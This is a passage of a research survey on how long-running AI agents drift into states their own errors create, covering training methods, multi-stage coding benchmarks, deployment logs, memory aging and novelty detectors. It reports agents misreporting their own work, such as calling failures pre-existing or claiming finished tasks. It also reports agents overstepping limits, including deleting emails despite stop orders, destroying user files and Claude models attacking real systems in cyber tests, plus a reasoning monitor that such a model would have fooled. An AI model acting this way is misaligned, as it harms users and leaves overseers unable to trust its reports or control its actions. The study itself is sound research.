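Training an agent on the states it reaches itself covers only the states it reaches during training. Lauffer and colleagues' student models handed over to the expert by turn 30, so the data show the expert recovering from at most 30 turns of student work. An agent that runs for 300 turns can reach states very different from these, and neither the expert's corrections nor the unit test at the end of a short training run covers them.

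Late turns also receive little weight within the runs that training does cover. In the ALFWorld experiment of Zhou and colleagues, the deepest third of turns contributed only 3.6% to 4.5% of the loss. Some efficient methods deliberately give late turns even less weight. Liao and colleagues replay recorded teacher histories and choose step t with probability proportional to κᵗ, where κ is at most 1. At κ = 0.8, step 20 gets about 1.4% of the weight of step 1. Their method matched or beat ordinary on-policy distillation without any tool calls during student training, but it gives the student the least practice on late steps, where an agent's own errors have had the most time to accumulate.

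Data the student generates also becomes outdated as the student changes. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) reports that after 40 training updates, the student was less likely to produce 99.15% of sampled beginnings from its earlier answers. This figure exaggerates the problem, since almost any update changes the probability of an exact long text, and an improved student may still make the same kind of mistake in different words.

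Other situations are missing from training because the environment can't produce them. The billing agent can find out from a test suite that it broke the parser, but no payroll clerk writes to ask why the tests are failing, and no colleague applies a hurried fix that changes the file again.

### Summaries that change as the agent learns

Training can also create a new shift. Some agents write summaries of their own history and then continue from the summary alone. Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *FoldAct*, trained such agents with reinforcement learning on search tasks. After a summary at turn t, the agent's input is

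sₜ = [original question, summaryₜ]

The same model writes the summary and chooses the next action, so each training update changes how it does both. If an update makes summaries slightly worse, the agent acts on poorer information and earns less reward, and the next update is computed from those runs. Shao and colleagues call this self-conditioning, though here the feedback comes through training updates as well as through the context.

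They contrast it with standard reinforcement learning, where they say observations don't depend on the policy. That is too strong, because any agent's actions affect what it sees next. The difference is that the same history can produce a different input after an update. This counts as a distributional shift under Wibowo and colleagues' stricter definition, because the mechanism that turns states into observations has changed.

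FoldAct adds a penalty for acting differently on the summary than on the full history:

KL(π(· | sₜ) ‖ π(· | h₀:ₜ))

where h₀:ₜ is everything that happened up to turn t. If a summary omits a fact that would change the next action, the two distributions differ and the loss rises. If the full history contains the agent's own false note and the summary repeats it, the distributions may agree, so the penalty does nothing to correct the mistake.

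The penalty kept training stable. Without it, the 7B agent began to produce very long, repetitive responses after about 50 training steps, and training collapsed at step 173. The penalty raised the share of exactly correct answers from 26.7% to 29.5% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, but barely changed it on PopQA (29.2% without the penalty, 29.0% with it). It also made each training step take nearly ten times as long, because the model had to process the full history again.

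The collapse is consistent with the feedback that Shao and colleagues describe. But reinforcement learning can become unstable for other reasons, and a penalty that restrains the policy might help with those too. Freezing the model that writes the summaries while training the one that acts would distinguish between these explanations, because the same history would then produce the same kind of summary throughout training.

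## Long-task benchmarks: what happens when agents build on their own work

Most coding benchmarks give an agent one request and a clean copy of a codebase, so a mistake affects only that task. In several benchmarks from 2026, the agent instead gets a series of requests and has to build on the code it wrote for the previous one. Errors then have more time to accumulate than in the training trials.

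### What a low success rate leaves open

In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 73 tasks from the histories of 53 open-source repositories. Each task follows one software feature through 2 to 10 stages, averaging 3.6. In one example, the first stage adds a command that starts a run, the second adds a command that also waits for the run to finish, and the third adds support for files. The agent keeps the same session and files throughout each task.

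After each stage, hidden tests check both the new and the existing behaviour, and the stage passes only if both sets of tests pass. Nobody tells the agent the result, and the code from a failed stage stays in place. At the end, further hidden tests check the whole feature. The table gives the results for all ten agents. The middle column covers only runs that had passed every earlier stage.

| Model | First stage | Later stages after a clean history | Whole feature |
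|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.6% | 79.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1% | 76.1% | 37.0% |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 60.3% | 75.0% | 34.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 31.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 60.3% | 70.9% | 26.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 61.6% | 65.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.6% | 66.2% | 23.3% |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 60.3% | 60.0% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.2% | 64.5% | 19.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.1% | 61.5% | 17.8% |
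| All agents | 62.7% | 70.1% | 28.5% |

The fall from 62.7% to 28.5% looks like the work of accumulating errors, but an agent whose reliability never changed would show nearly the same fall. An average task has one first stage and 2.6 later ones, so the chance of passing them all is about

0.627 × 0.701²·⁶ ≈ 0.25

The same product gives 46% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 15% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, both close to the observed rates. The check is rough because tasks differ in length and short ones raise the average. The benchmark has 16 tasks with two stages, 23 with three, 21 with four and 13 with more. Applying the two rates to each length separately gives about 27%.

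The fit is worse for the longest tasks. The 13 tasks with five or more stages average six stages. The product for six stages is about 11%, but only 2 of 130 runs (1.5%) produced a working feature. Failures at earlier stages can't explain this shortfall, because the product already assumes that a run ends at its first failure. The long features may be harder from the start, or code that passed its tests may still have made the next stage harder.

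### After a failed stage

Evidence of self-induced shift has to come from how agents perform after making a mistake. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that agents passed a stage's tests of new behaviour 70.2% of the time when they had passed the previous stage and 22.6% of the time when they had failed it. Every agent did worse after a failed stage. Once a run had failed a stage, it failed an average of 85.1% of its remaining stages.

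Three language models read the records of the runs and judged why later stages had failed. By majority vote, errors left over from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of these failures, as the whole cause in 47.1% and part of the cause in 25.9%. One of the researchers labelled a sample without seeing the models' verdicts and agreed with them on all 90 comparable cases.

Success rates differed by 47.6 percentage points between stages that followed a pass and stages that followed a failure. Other differences between early and late stages mattered much less. Among runs with clean histories, pass rates at the second, third and later stages ranged from 66.6% to 77.7%, with no downward trend. Selection could hide a modest decline, since the runs still clean at stage four tend to be those of better agents on easier tasks. Success rates were 5 to 6 points lower in stages where the harness had compacted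 the context than in stages of similar length without compaction. Runs with at least 8,000 words of accumulated specifications did 6.4 points worse than runs with 1,500 to 3,000 words.

Differences in skill could also explain that large gap. An agent that fails one stage may be bad at that kind of task, in which case it would probably have failed the next stage even if it had started from correct code. Comparing agents at the same stage of the same task removes differences in task difficulty, and the gap barely shrinks, to 72.6% against 29.0%. But the agents that passed the previous stage are still different from the agents that failed it, so this comparison doesn't remove differences in skill.

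We can estimate how much of the gap fixed differences in skill could produce. Suppose each agent-task pair has a fixed probability p of passing any stage, regardless of earlier results. The pass rate is then E[p²]/E[p] after a pass and (E[p] − E[p²])/(1 − E[p]) after a failure, where E is the average over all pairs. If E[p] is the first-stage rate of 62.7% and the rate after a pass is 70.2%, the rate after a failure would be 50%. The observed rate was 22.6%, so on these assumptions skill accounts for less than half of the gap. The calculation assumes that later stages are as hard as first ones, and it mixes two slightly different pass rates. A direct test would be to take runs that had just failed, replace the faulty code with correct code in half of them, and compare results on the next stage.

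### Broken code or a worse agent

Only the agent edits the files in these tasks, and every agent receives the same specifications in the same order. So when an error from stage one makes stage two fail, the agent itself caused the departure from a correct run. The agent has not necessarily become less accurate, because the first error persists, as in Kääriäinen's string of digits. If the command that starts a run returns the wrong identifier, a second command that calls it will fail its tests even if the agent writes the second command perfectly.

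The run records suggest that the main problem is that errors persist, because agents carried on as if nothing had happened. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so detection seems to be a bigger obstacle than repair. Among the nine agents that ran in Claude Code, the median number of tool calls was only 4% to 18% higher after a failed stage than after a passed one. Claude Opus 5.5 spent almost the same share of its calls on testing after failed and passed stages, about 15%.

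The agents' own tests gave them little reason to recheck earlier work. In 713 stages that came after a failed stage, the agent's last test still passed, but only 24.5% of these stages passed the hidden tests of new behaviour. An agent that has misread a requirement will usually write a test with the same misreading. For example, the billing agent could test its parser on 04/03/2026, wrongly expect 3 April, and see the test pass.

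In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent called the failure unrelated or pre-existing. It had run the same test on the stage's starting code in only 23 of those 321. Calling a failure pre-existing can be true but misleading, because the agent may have caused it in an earlier stage. In that case, the agent is in effect treating a shift it caused as one that came from outside.

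### The same work from correct code and from the agent's own

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as EvoClaw, comes closer to the missing comparison. It divides the histories of seven large open-source projects into 98 scored milestones, each a coherent piece of development. In the continuous setting, the agent works through a project's milestones in one session and builds on its own code. In the independent setting, it starts each milestone from the correct codebase, as if the project's real developers had done all the earlier work.

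Scores were above 80% in the independent setting, but the highest score in the continuous setting was 38.03%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenHands, an open-source harness. The drop varied by project. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% when it started from correct code and 21.1% when it built on its own code.

Both figures use the same metric. For each milestone, recall is the share of required new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision compares the tests it fixes with the tests it breaks:

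precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of P and R, 2PR/(P + R), averaged over milestones and then over projects. Deng and colleagues also report a resolve rate, which counts a milestone only if every test passes. The best continuous resolve rate was 13.37%, from Gemini 3 Pro, which is not comparable with the 80%.

The score falls steeply when an agent breaks old tests. An average milestone has 17 new tests and more than 6,000 old ones. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 100 old ones has a recall of 100%, a precision of 15% and a score of 26%. An agent with a continuous score of 38% may therefore have written a lot of new code that works.

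The 80% score in the independent setting is partly a result of how the researchers built the benchmark. While writing the specifications, annotators had a strong coding agent attempt each milestone in isolation, looked at the tests it failed, and added information that the agent could not have inferred. They repeated this until the best models typically reached 80% to 90%. These revisions are unlikely to explain most of the gap, because agents in both settings read the same specifications, and the first round of revision changed scores by only about five points per milestone.

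The independent runs also show that later milestones had lower scores in the continuous setting because of something the agent carried forward, not because those milestones were harder. In the independent setting, the cumulative score grew almost in a straight line from the first milestone to the last, while in the continuous setting it levelled off.

The comparison doesn't show which part of that inheritance was responsible, because the continuous agent keeps both its earlier files and its earlier conversation, while an agent that starts from correct code also starts with an empty context. Some agents also gave up near the end of a long sequence, which can't happen in the same way when each milestone is a separate task.

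Two findings suggest that the problem lies in the files. Cumulative recall kept growing almost linearly in the stronger models while precision levelled off, so the agents kept implementing new features but couldn't stop damage to old ones from building up. For Claude Opus 4.6, Deng and colleagues also took each test that went from passing to failing and tracked it through all later milestones. Failures inherited from earlier milestones made up a growing share of all failures.

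FeatureArc found that 11.1% of all runs broke older behaviour. The rate was only 3.3% among runs that ended with a working feature, which seems to contradict SWE-Milestone's results, but that figure leaves out the runs whose feature failed. SWE-Milestone also has longer sequences (9 to 23 milestones), covers whole projects instead of single features, and tested older models.

### Extending the code without the conversation

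*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) removes one of the two routes by giving agents a new specification and the code from the previous checkpoint, but none of the earlier conversation. The agent's past can therefore affect its work only through the files. The benchmark has 36 hand-written problems with 196 checkpoints in total. The specifications describe only what the program should do and leave its internal design to the agent.

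None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, or 28.1% if tests from earlier checkpoints are ignored. The core tests cover only what the specification explicitly asks for. Across models, the share of checkpoints that passed them fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. This decline is weaker evidence than the one in SWE-Milestone, because the later checkpoints may have been harder and no agent attempted them from a correct solution for comparison.

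The more unusual measurements concern code quality. One is structural erosion, the concentration of a program's complexity in a few functions. A function's mass is its number of independent paths (cyclomatic complexity) times the square root of its length in lines, and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, if a program has one 100-line function of complexity 12 and four 25-line functions of complexity 3, its total mass is 120 + 4 × 15 = 180, so its erosion is 120/180, or about 0.67. The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

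Erosion rose during 77% of runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding cases to its main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It wrote nearly identical code for each of seven command-line options and never created a shared helper.

Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same measures for 473 Python repositories on GitHub. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the repositories, and verbosity averaged 0.44 and 0.19 respectively. Only 18 of the repositories were more verbose than the average agent checkpoint. If published human code is the reference distribution, agents that extend their own programs are making their own input increasingly unusual. The claim that agents' code also degrades five to seven times faster than the repositories is less certain, because a checkpoint can double the size of a small new program,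 while a commit often changes a few lines of a mature one.

Over three to eight checkpoints, messy code does not appear to be the main cause of later failures. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints that were fully correct also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, or from 28.1% to 24.0% when the older tests were excluded. The prompt may have harmed performance in some other way, such as by distracting the model from the specification. Still, an input can move far from the reference distribution without being the reason that an agent fails.

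### What kinds of failure appear in long runs

Coding benchmarks have tests that can locate an error, but in other domains researchers have to read the record of a run and decide what went wrong. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues did this for web browsing, operating-system commands, databases and simulated robots. They collected more than 3,100 runs with variants of GPT-5 and Claude 4, and made tasks longer by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks.

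Success did not decline evenly with length. It held up at first and then dropped sharply, at a point that differed between domains. A language model sorted the failures into seven types:

- The environment changed or returned an error, and the agent didn't register it.
- The agent misunderstood the instruction.
- It made a bad plan or chose a bad action.
- Its earlier mistakes accumulated.
- It made a false assumption.
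- It ignored a constraint that was still in its context.
- Information it needed had dropped out of its context.

The first four types, which the paper groups as process risks, made up 72.5% of failures, and the other three made up 27.5%. The 72.5% includes misread instructions and planning errors that need no earlier mistake, so it is not an estimate of self-induced shift. The category closest to self-induced shift is the accumulation of earlier mistakes. In the database example, an agent builds an intermediate table without excluding deleted records, and every later analysis that uses the table gives inflated results.

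Even that category is hard to count. Wang, Bai and colleagues say that one run can show several types of failure at once, and that planning errors often occur early and spread through later actions. A judge could correctly label such a run either "planning error", for the first mistake, or "accumulation", for what followed. Two experts who independently labelled 40 failed runs reached a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model and a human annotator reached 0.84, also on 40 runs. The labels are a useful guide to what goes wrong in long tasks, but they can't show whether later steps would have succeeded without the first error, because nobody reran the tasks with that error removed.

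### Time horizons and the risk of failure within a run

The best-known measure of performance on long tasks is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long a task takes a human expert. If a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours, METR predicts it will succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert ten hours. METR also reports an 80% horizon and estimates both from more than a hundred software tasks. Recent models solve most of these tasks, which makes their horizons more sensitive to the method of analysis. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

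Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and some researchers have treated this decline as a survival curve, in which an agent survives until it fails. The hazard is the risk that an agent that has not yet failed will fail in the next minute. Zhao (2026) traces this argument in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. In 2025, Toby Ord observed that a constant hazard per minute of human time fitted METR's data well. This is the constant-accuracy model again, with minutes instead of steps, and it gives each agent a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

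If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should also be about a third of the 50% horizon. Later fits gave flatter curves, and in 2026 Ord concluded that hazards probably decline as a task goes on. If so, agents would become more reliable the further they got into a task, which is the opposite of what we would expect if errors compounded.

Zhao shows that the curve can't support this conclusion, because each task appears in it at only one length. The hazard can seem to fall because tasks differ in difficulty, even when no agent becomes more reliable during a run. In the earlier mix of easy and hard tasks, the failure rate averages 1% per step at the start. By step 200, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, so the remaining runs are nearly all on easy tasks, and their failure rate averages about 0.15% per step.

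The result is more general than this example. METR fits a curve of the form

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where S is the success rate, t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is then 4^(−1/β). Suppose that the accumulated hazard within a task grows as tᵏ, multiplied by a hidden difficulty that varies between tasks but doesn't depend on their length. If k is below 1, the hazard falls during a run, and if k is above 1, it rises. Zhao proves that some distribution of difficulty produces exactly the same curve for every k from β upwards. A model with horizons of ten hours and one hour has a β of 0.6, so its curve is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard. The same is true whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon.

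Running each task several times provides more information. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, a model that succeeds once on a task will usually succeed again. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of a task of length t both succeed is S(2^(1/k) t), so comparing that chance with the single-run success curve gives k. Merlet Echavarría (2026) found that the single-run 50% horizon is 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. In Zhao's model, that ratio implies a k of about 1.6, which means the hazard rises during a task.

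That estimate also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption on a chain of small calculations, each of which used the previous result. The first 24 steps of a 48-step task were identical to a 24-step task. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps.

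The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. The prompt is fixed before the agent does anything, so any policy would face the same difficulty. Long tasks can therefore be harder from the start for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions, and in a survival analysis of success rates this would wrongly appear as a hazard that rises during the run.

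Zhao's step-by-step records also allow a comparison within each run, which doesn't need that assumption. In the same experiment, the share of 48-step runs that were correct throughout was 49.5 percentage points lower than a constant hazard would have given, so the risk of failure rose during the runs. Earlier wrong answers can't have caused the rise, because the analysis counts only the first wrong answer in each run. This hazard describes agents with clean histories, like the middle column of the FeatureArc table. It excludes self-conditioning and inherited defects, which begin only after the first error.

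Studies that score every step cover that period, but they can run into the problem of persistence. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models on synthetic tasks such as keeping account balances through a series of transactions. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after an error. Yet in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a curve that assumes a constant success rate per step fit the fall in overall success with task length better than the alternatives did. A good fit to that curve therefore doesn't rule out a decline within runs. The decline could mean that the agents became less accurate, or only that one wrong balance carried over into the later ones. Sinha and colleagues' way of scoring the running sum avoids this ambiguity.

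## Records from real use

Developers in real projects interrupt the agent, change their requests and return to the same code for months. Researchers can use logs of this work to see which mistakes people notice and what consequences those mistakes have, but each log records only one course of events.

### What developers object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. Nearly three quarters came from chat histories that developers had published alongside their code. The rest came from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers agreed to share.

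GPT-5.4 labelled the sessions in three passes. It first read each whole session and listed every episode in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In the second pass, it discarded 46% of these episodes because the quoted evidence did not support them. The most common error was recording that the agent had not done something when it could have done it outside the visible log. In the third pass, it labelled the remaining 16,118 episodes by kind, cause, damage and resolution. Two people checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine. On a sample of 100, GPT-5.4's labels matched the human labels 84% of the time for the kind of failure, 72% for its cause and 64% for the severity of the damage.

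An episode can belong to more than one kind:

| Kind of failure | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.6% |
| Writing faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.6% |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 10.2% |
| Issuing malformed commands or tool calls | 2.9% |

For faulty code and false reports, GPT-5.4 could not determine the cause about half the time, because these failures often depend on the state of the project or a running program, which the chat doesn't record. In one session, an agent reported that all ten parts of a task were complete, and the developer then hit an error because a database column was missing. The agent may never have created the column, or may have created it in the wrong database. No cause label covers mistakes that result from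 the agent's own earlier mistakes, so the study doesn't measure how common self-induced shift is.

In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. The agent damaged something in 1,372 episodes, or 8.5%. Of these, 75.8% (6.5% of all episodes) affected the code or the current task, for example by breaking a build, and 18.5% (1.6% of all episodes) affected the wider project, for example through a commit to the wrong branch. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. These figures leave out false reports that the work is finished, which damage no files but alter the agent's later inputs because they stay in the context.

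Only 1,504 episodes had a visible resolution. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 5.5% the developer took over. The agent corrected itself in the remaining 3.0%, or 45 episodes. The self-correction rate was 20.2% for malformed commands and tool calls. Tang and colleagues attribute this higher rate to the immediate feedback from shells and tools. It must also be a share of resolved episodes, probably 19 out of 94, because a fifth of all such errors would be more than the 45 self-corrections in the entire dataset.

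Both percentages understate how often agents correct themselves. When an agent mistypes a path, reads the error message and tries again, the developer has nothing to object to, so the episode never enters the data. The difference between the percentages is more informative, because it shows that agents recovered more often when the environment returned an error message. This fits the FeatureArc finding that agents rarely noticed earlier errors their own tests had missed.

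Episodes also tended to recur across sessions in the same repository. The next session had at least one episode 51.9% of the time after a session with one, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. Damaged code could explain this, but so could lasting differences between repositories. If sessions went wrong 20% of the time in half of the repositories and 62% of the time in the other half, regardless of what happened in earlier sessions, the two rates would still be about 52% and 34%. A developer who objects to everything would have the same effect as a difficult project. To separate these explanations, someone would have to replay the later session from undamaged code, and the logs contain no such replays.

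### Old beliefs behind later actions

In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for beliefs that agents keep after the evidence stops supporting them. They sampled 100 sessions from SWE-chat, so their data overlap with those of Tang and colleagues. A language model searched for chains in which an agent relied on an earlier fact about the project, contradictory evidence appeared, and the result was a failed task, a user correction or an unsafe change. It proposed 60 chains, and 40 remained after a check of the cited turns and their order.

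Peng and colleagues call these chains candidates because the order of events does not prove that the old belief caused the later action. Finding 40 chains in 100 sessions also does not mean that 40% of sessions had the problem, because one session can contain several chains. The chains may also mix self-induced shift with external novelty, because a belief can be wrong from the start or become wrong when someone changes the project.

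Peng and colleagues built a separate test with 150 coding cases to measure the effect of a false belief. They changed one entry in the agent's stored memory and kept the task, the files and the other entries the same. The agent reached a correct and safe outcome in 80.7% of cases when the entry was correct and in 38.7% when it was false. The share of cases with an unsafe action rose from zero to 42.7%. In their example, an entry wrongly states that a repository branch is unprotected, so the agent tries to overwrite the branch's history when it should open a request for review.

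This is strong evidence that a single false record can cause serious failures. It doesn't show how often agents write them, because the researchers planted the false records in cases where they mattered.

Before the agent acts, the proposed remedy removes or changes one memory entry at a time and has the agent plan again. If the planned action changes, the system checks that entry against the project or asks the developer, and it saves any correction for later tasks. A separate check then examines the new plan. With this system, the agent was correct and safe in 93.3% of the cases with a false entry. This is higher than the ordinary agent's rate with a correct entry, so the extra checks probably prevented other mistakes too.

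### Agent aging

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, use "aging" for the decline in an agent's reliability as its memory accumulates and changes, even though the model's weights stay the same. They discuss deployed agents, but their evidence comes from a constructed test called AgingBench. A program generates a long series of conversations, and after each one the agent's memory system updates what it has stored:

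Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, Hₜ)

Here Mₜ is the memory before session t is stored, Hₜ is the dialogue in that session, and U is the procedure that writes the new memory. At checkpoints, the agent answers questions from its memory without changing it. The researchers ran more than 400 such histories, each 50 to 200 sessions long, with ten memory systems and six models. They distinguish four mechanisms:

- In compression aging, rewriting the memory removes a detail that the agent will need later.
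- In interference aging, similar entries accumulate and the agent uses the wrong one.
- In revision aging, a fact changes but the agent gives the old value, or fails to work out something that depends on the history of changes.
- In maintenance aging, an operator replaces the model that maintains the memory, or moves the stored data, and the agent loses something it knew.

In AgingBench, only compression is clearly self-induced, and only if we count the memory system as part of the agent. Interference depends largely on what users say, revision starts with a change in the world, and maintenance starts with an operator. The conversations also don't depend on the agent's answers, so a wrong answer in session 10 doesn't affect what a user asks in session 20. AgingBench therefore isolates the effects of memory from those of edited files and colleagues' reactions to the agent.

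Accuracy generally declined over the sessions, at rates that varied between memory systems. Agents did particularly badly on derived facts, such as how many times a value had changed. Accuracy on these fell sharply as updates accumulated, even when the whole history was in the context, so lost information can't be the only cause. Replacing the model that maintained a memory caused some systems to lose facts they had previously kept, but barely affected systems that retrieve stored entries.

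To find the source of wrong answers, Zhu and colleagues repeat the same questions, first giving the agent perfect retrieval from its own memory and then giving it the relevant passages from the original conversations. Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy is 50% normally, 65% with perfect retrieval and 90% with the original passages. Retrieval would then account for 15 points of the loss, writing to memory for 25, and the model's use of the evidence for the last 10. Zhu and colleagues caution that these differences suggest where to make repairs but don't give a unique division of causes.

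### Cases in which an agent's record misled it

Published cases include details that aggregate figures lack. They can establish that a mechanism occurs in practice, but not how often, because people publicise them when something has gone badly or strangely wrong.

In a well-documented early case from 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played *Pokémon Blue*, where the player has to bring a thirsty guard a drink from a vending machine to get past him. In later remakes, he wants a special tea instead. Gemini confused the versions and spent many hours looking for the tea, which doesn't exist in the original.

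The initial error came from the model's training, but the agent's own records helped such errors persist. The harness summarised the agent's actions every 100 turns, compressed those summaries every 1,000 turns, and kept a list of current goals. A false statement could spread through both the summaries and the goals, which Google called "context poisoning". Undoing this often took a very long time. A second copy of Gemini reviewed the play every 25 turns to catch such errors, but it sometimes reinforced them. In another run, the prompt told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. This avoided several of the false beliefs but may also have kept the model from using helpful knowledge.

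Also in 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Google's coding agent to move some files into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page, the agent's command to create the folder failed, but the agent didn't recognise the failure and moved the files to a folder that did not exist. A move command can treat a missing folder's name as a new file name, so each file replaces the one before. Gupta reported losing all but one of the files. The agent relied on a false record of its own action, and checking the folder before moving anything would have exposed the error.

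In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Yue had told the agent to suggest deletions but take no action until she approved them. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness had to summarise the context, and the summary lost the instruction, according to an explanation by Yue that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Chen found the same kind of failure in experiments on summarised rules. The lost instruction explains why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it continued after Yue sent several messages telling it to stop.

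Short accounts often omit the detail needed to identify a cause. Willison (2026) also quotes Thibault Sottiaux's explanation of why GPT-5.6 deleted some users' files in Codex. The model had tried to redefine $HOME, which normally points to the user's personal folder, as a temporary folder. It then deleted $HOME by mistake. The model may have wrongly assumed that the redefinition had taken effect, which would make this similar to Gupta's case, or it may have named the wrong folder.

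### Cyber tests with real internet access

Anthropic disclosed a more serious set of cases in 2026. In seven runs of cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were told to attack a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

In July, after reviewing 141,006 runs, Anthropic reported three incidents, which it at first considered closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour. In September, it added a fourth incident and revised this explanation, concluding that the models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity. Many of those transcripts came from tests unrelated to hacking, so the total can't be used to calculate a failure rate for models in this situation.

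The cause is mixed, as in the case where the billing agent's supplier changed its date format. The open connection and the false instruction were external. The attacks on real systems were self-induced if the reference policy would have checked its surroundings and stopped.

Anthropic tested how much context affected one model's judgement by showing fresh copies of the model each tool output from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions during the incident. A second model showed a smaller gap, 66% against 31%, in the part of its run where it was considering whether the internet was real. Removing the context removed both the model's earlier reasoning and the testers' false instruction, so this comparison can't separate self-induced bias from the effect of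 the instruction.

In another experiment, Anthropic restarted the first model near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last item in its context, in 55% when one of its own turns followed the reminder, and in 40% when three did. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. The decline may be partly due to the reminder being further back in the context, since Anthropic ran no comparison with an equal amount of unrelated text after it.

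The false belief that the systems were not real only partly explains the models' actions. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the first model more likely to acknowledge that they were, but did not significantly change what it did. It stopped using the same route only when told explicitly that it had reached the public internet. A third model recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack and almost never questioned that assumption.

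Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in tests. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the run would have missed the first model's incident, because it accepted the model's claim that its environment was simulated.

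## Detector tests on robots trained by imitation

A novelty detector scores how much an input differs from the reference distribution and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Unlike a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning, it doesn't depend on the agent's own account of its situation.

Researchers have tested such detectors on robot arms trained by behaviour cloning. Robots suit these tests because their tasks are short, success is easy to judge, and a researcher can alter the scene or leave it alone. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) attributes failures outside the training distribution partly to errors that compound in states the policy caused. Other failures begin with an outside change, such as a moved camera.

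### Ways to score novelty

A detector needs a score, a reference set and a threshold. A neural network first turns each observation, usually camera images and the robot's joint positions, into a list of numbers called features. The detector then computes a score from the features, which should be higher for less familiar observations.

The simplest score comes from PCA-kmeans, which compresses the features of the training images, groups them into 64 clusters, and scores a new observation by its distance from the nearest cluster centre.

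A second approach estimates how likely an observation is under a model of the familiar ones. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, introduced a score of this kind called logpZO. In training, they pair each observation O with random noise Z from a standard bell curve, and a network f learns the direction from one to the other, Z − O. For a new observation, the score is

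‖O + f(O, 0)‖²

If the observation is familiar, the sum inside the bars looks like ordinary noise. If not, it tends to be larger.

Random network distillation trains one network to copy the outputs of another, whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is accurate on familiar data and usually poor elsewhere, so the difference between the two outputs is the score. An ensemble contains several policies trained on the same data. The policies should agree where that data makes the correct action clear, so disagreement is a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

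Many of these ideas come from work on images, which *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) summarises. Researchers trained some early detectors to rebuild normal images, hoping they would rebuild strange ones badly, but the detectors often rebuilt those well too. Some density models gave strange images a higher likelihood than normal ones. PatchCore, from 2022, stores features of small patches of normal images and compares new patches with them.

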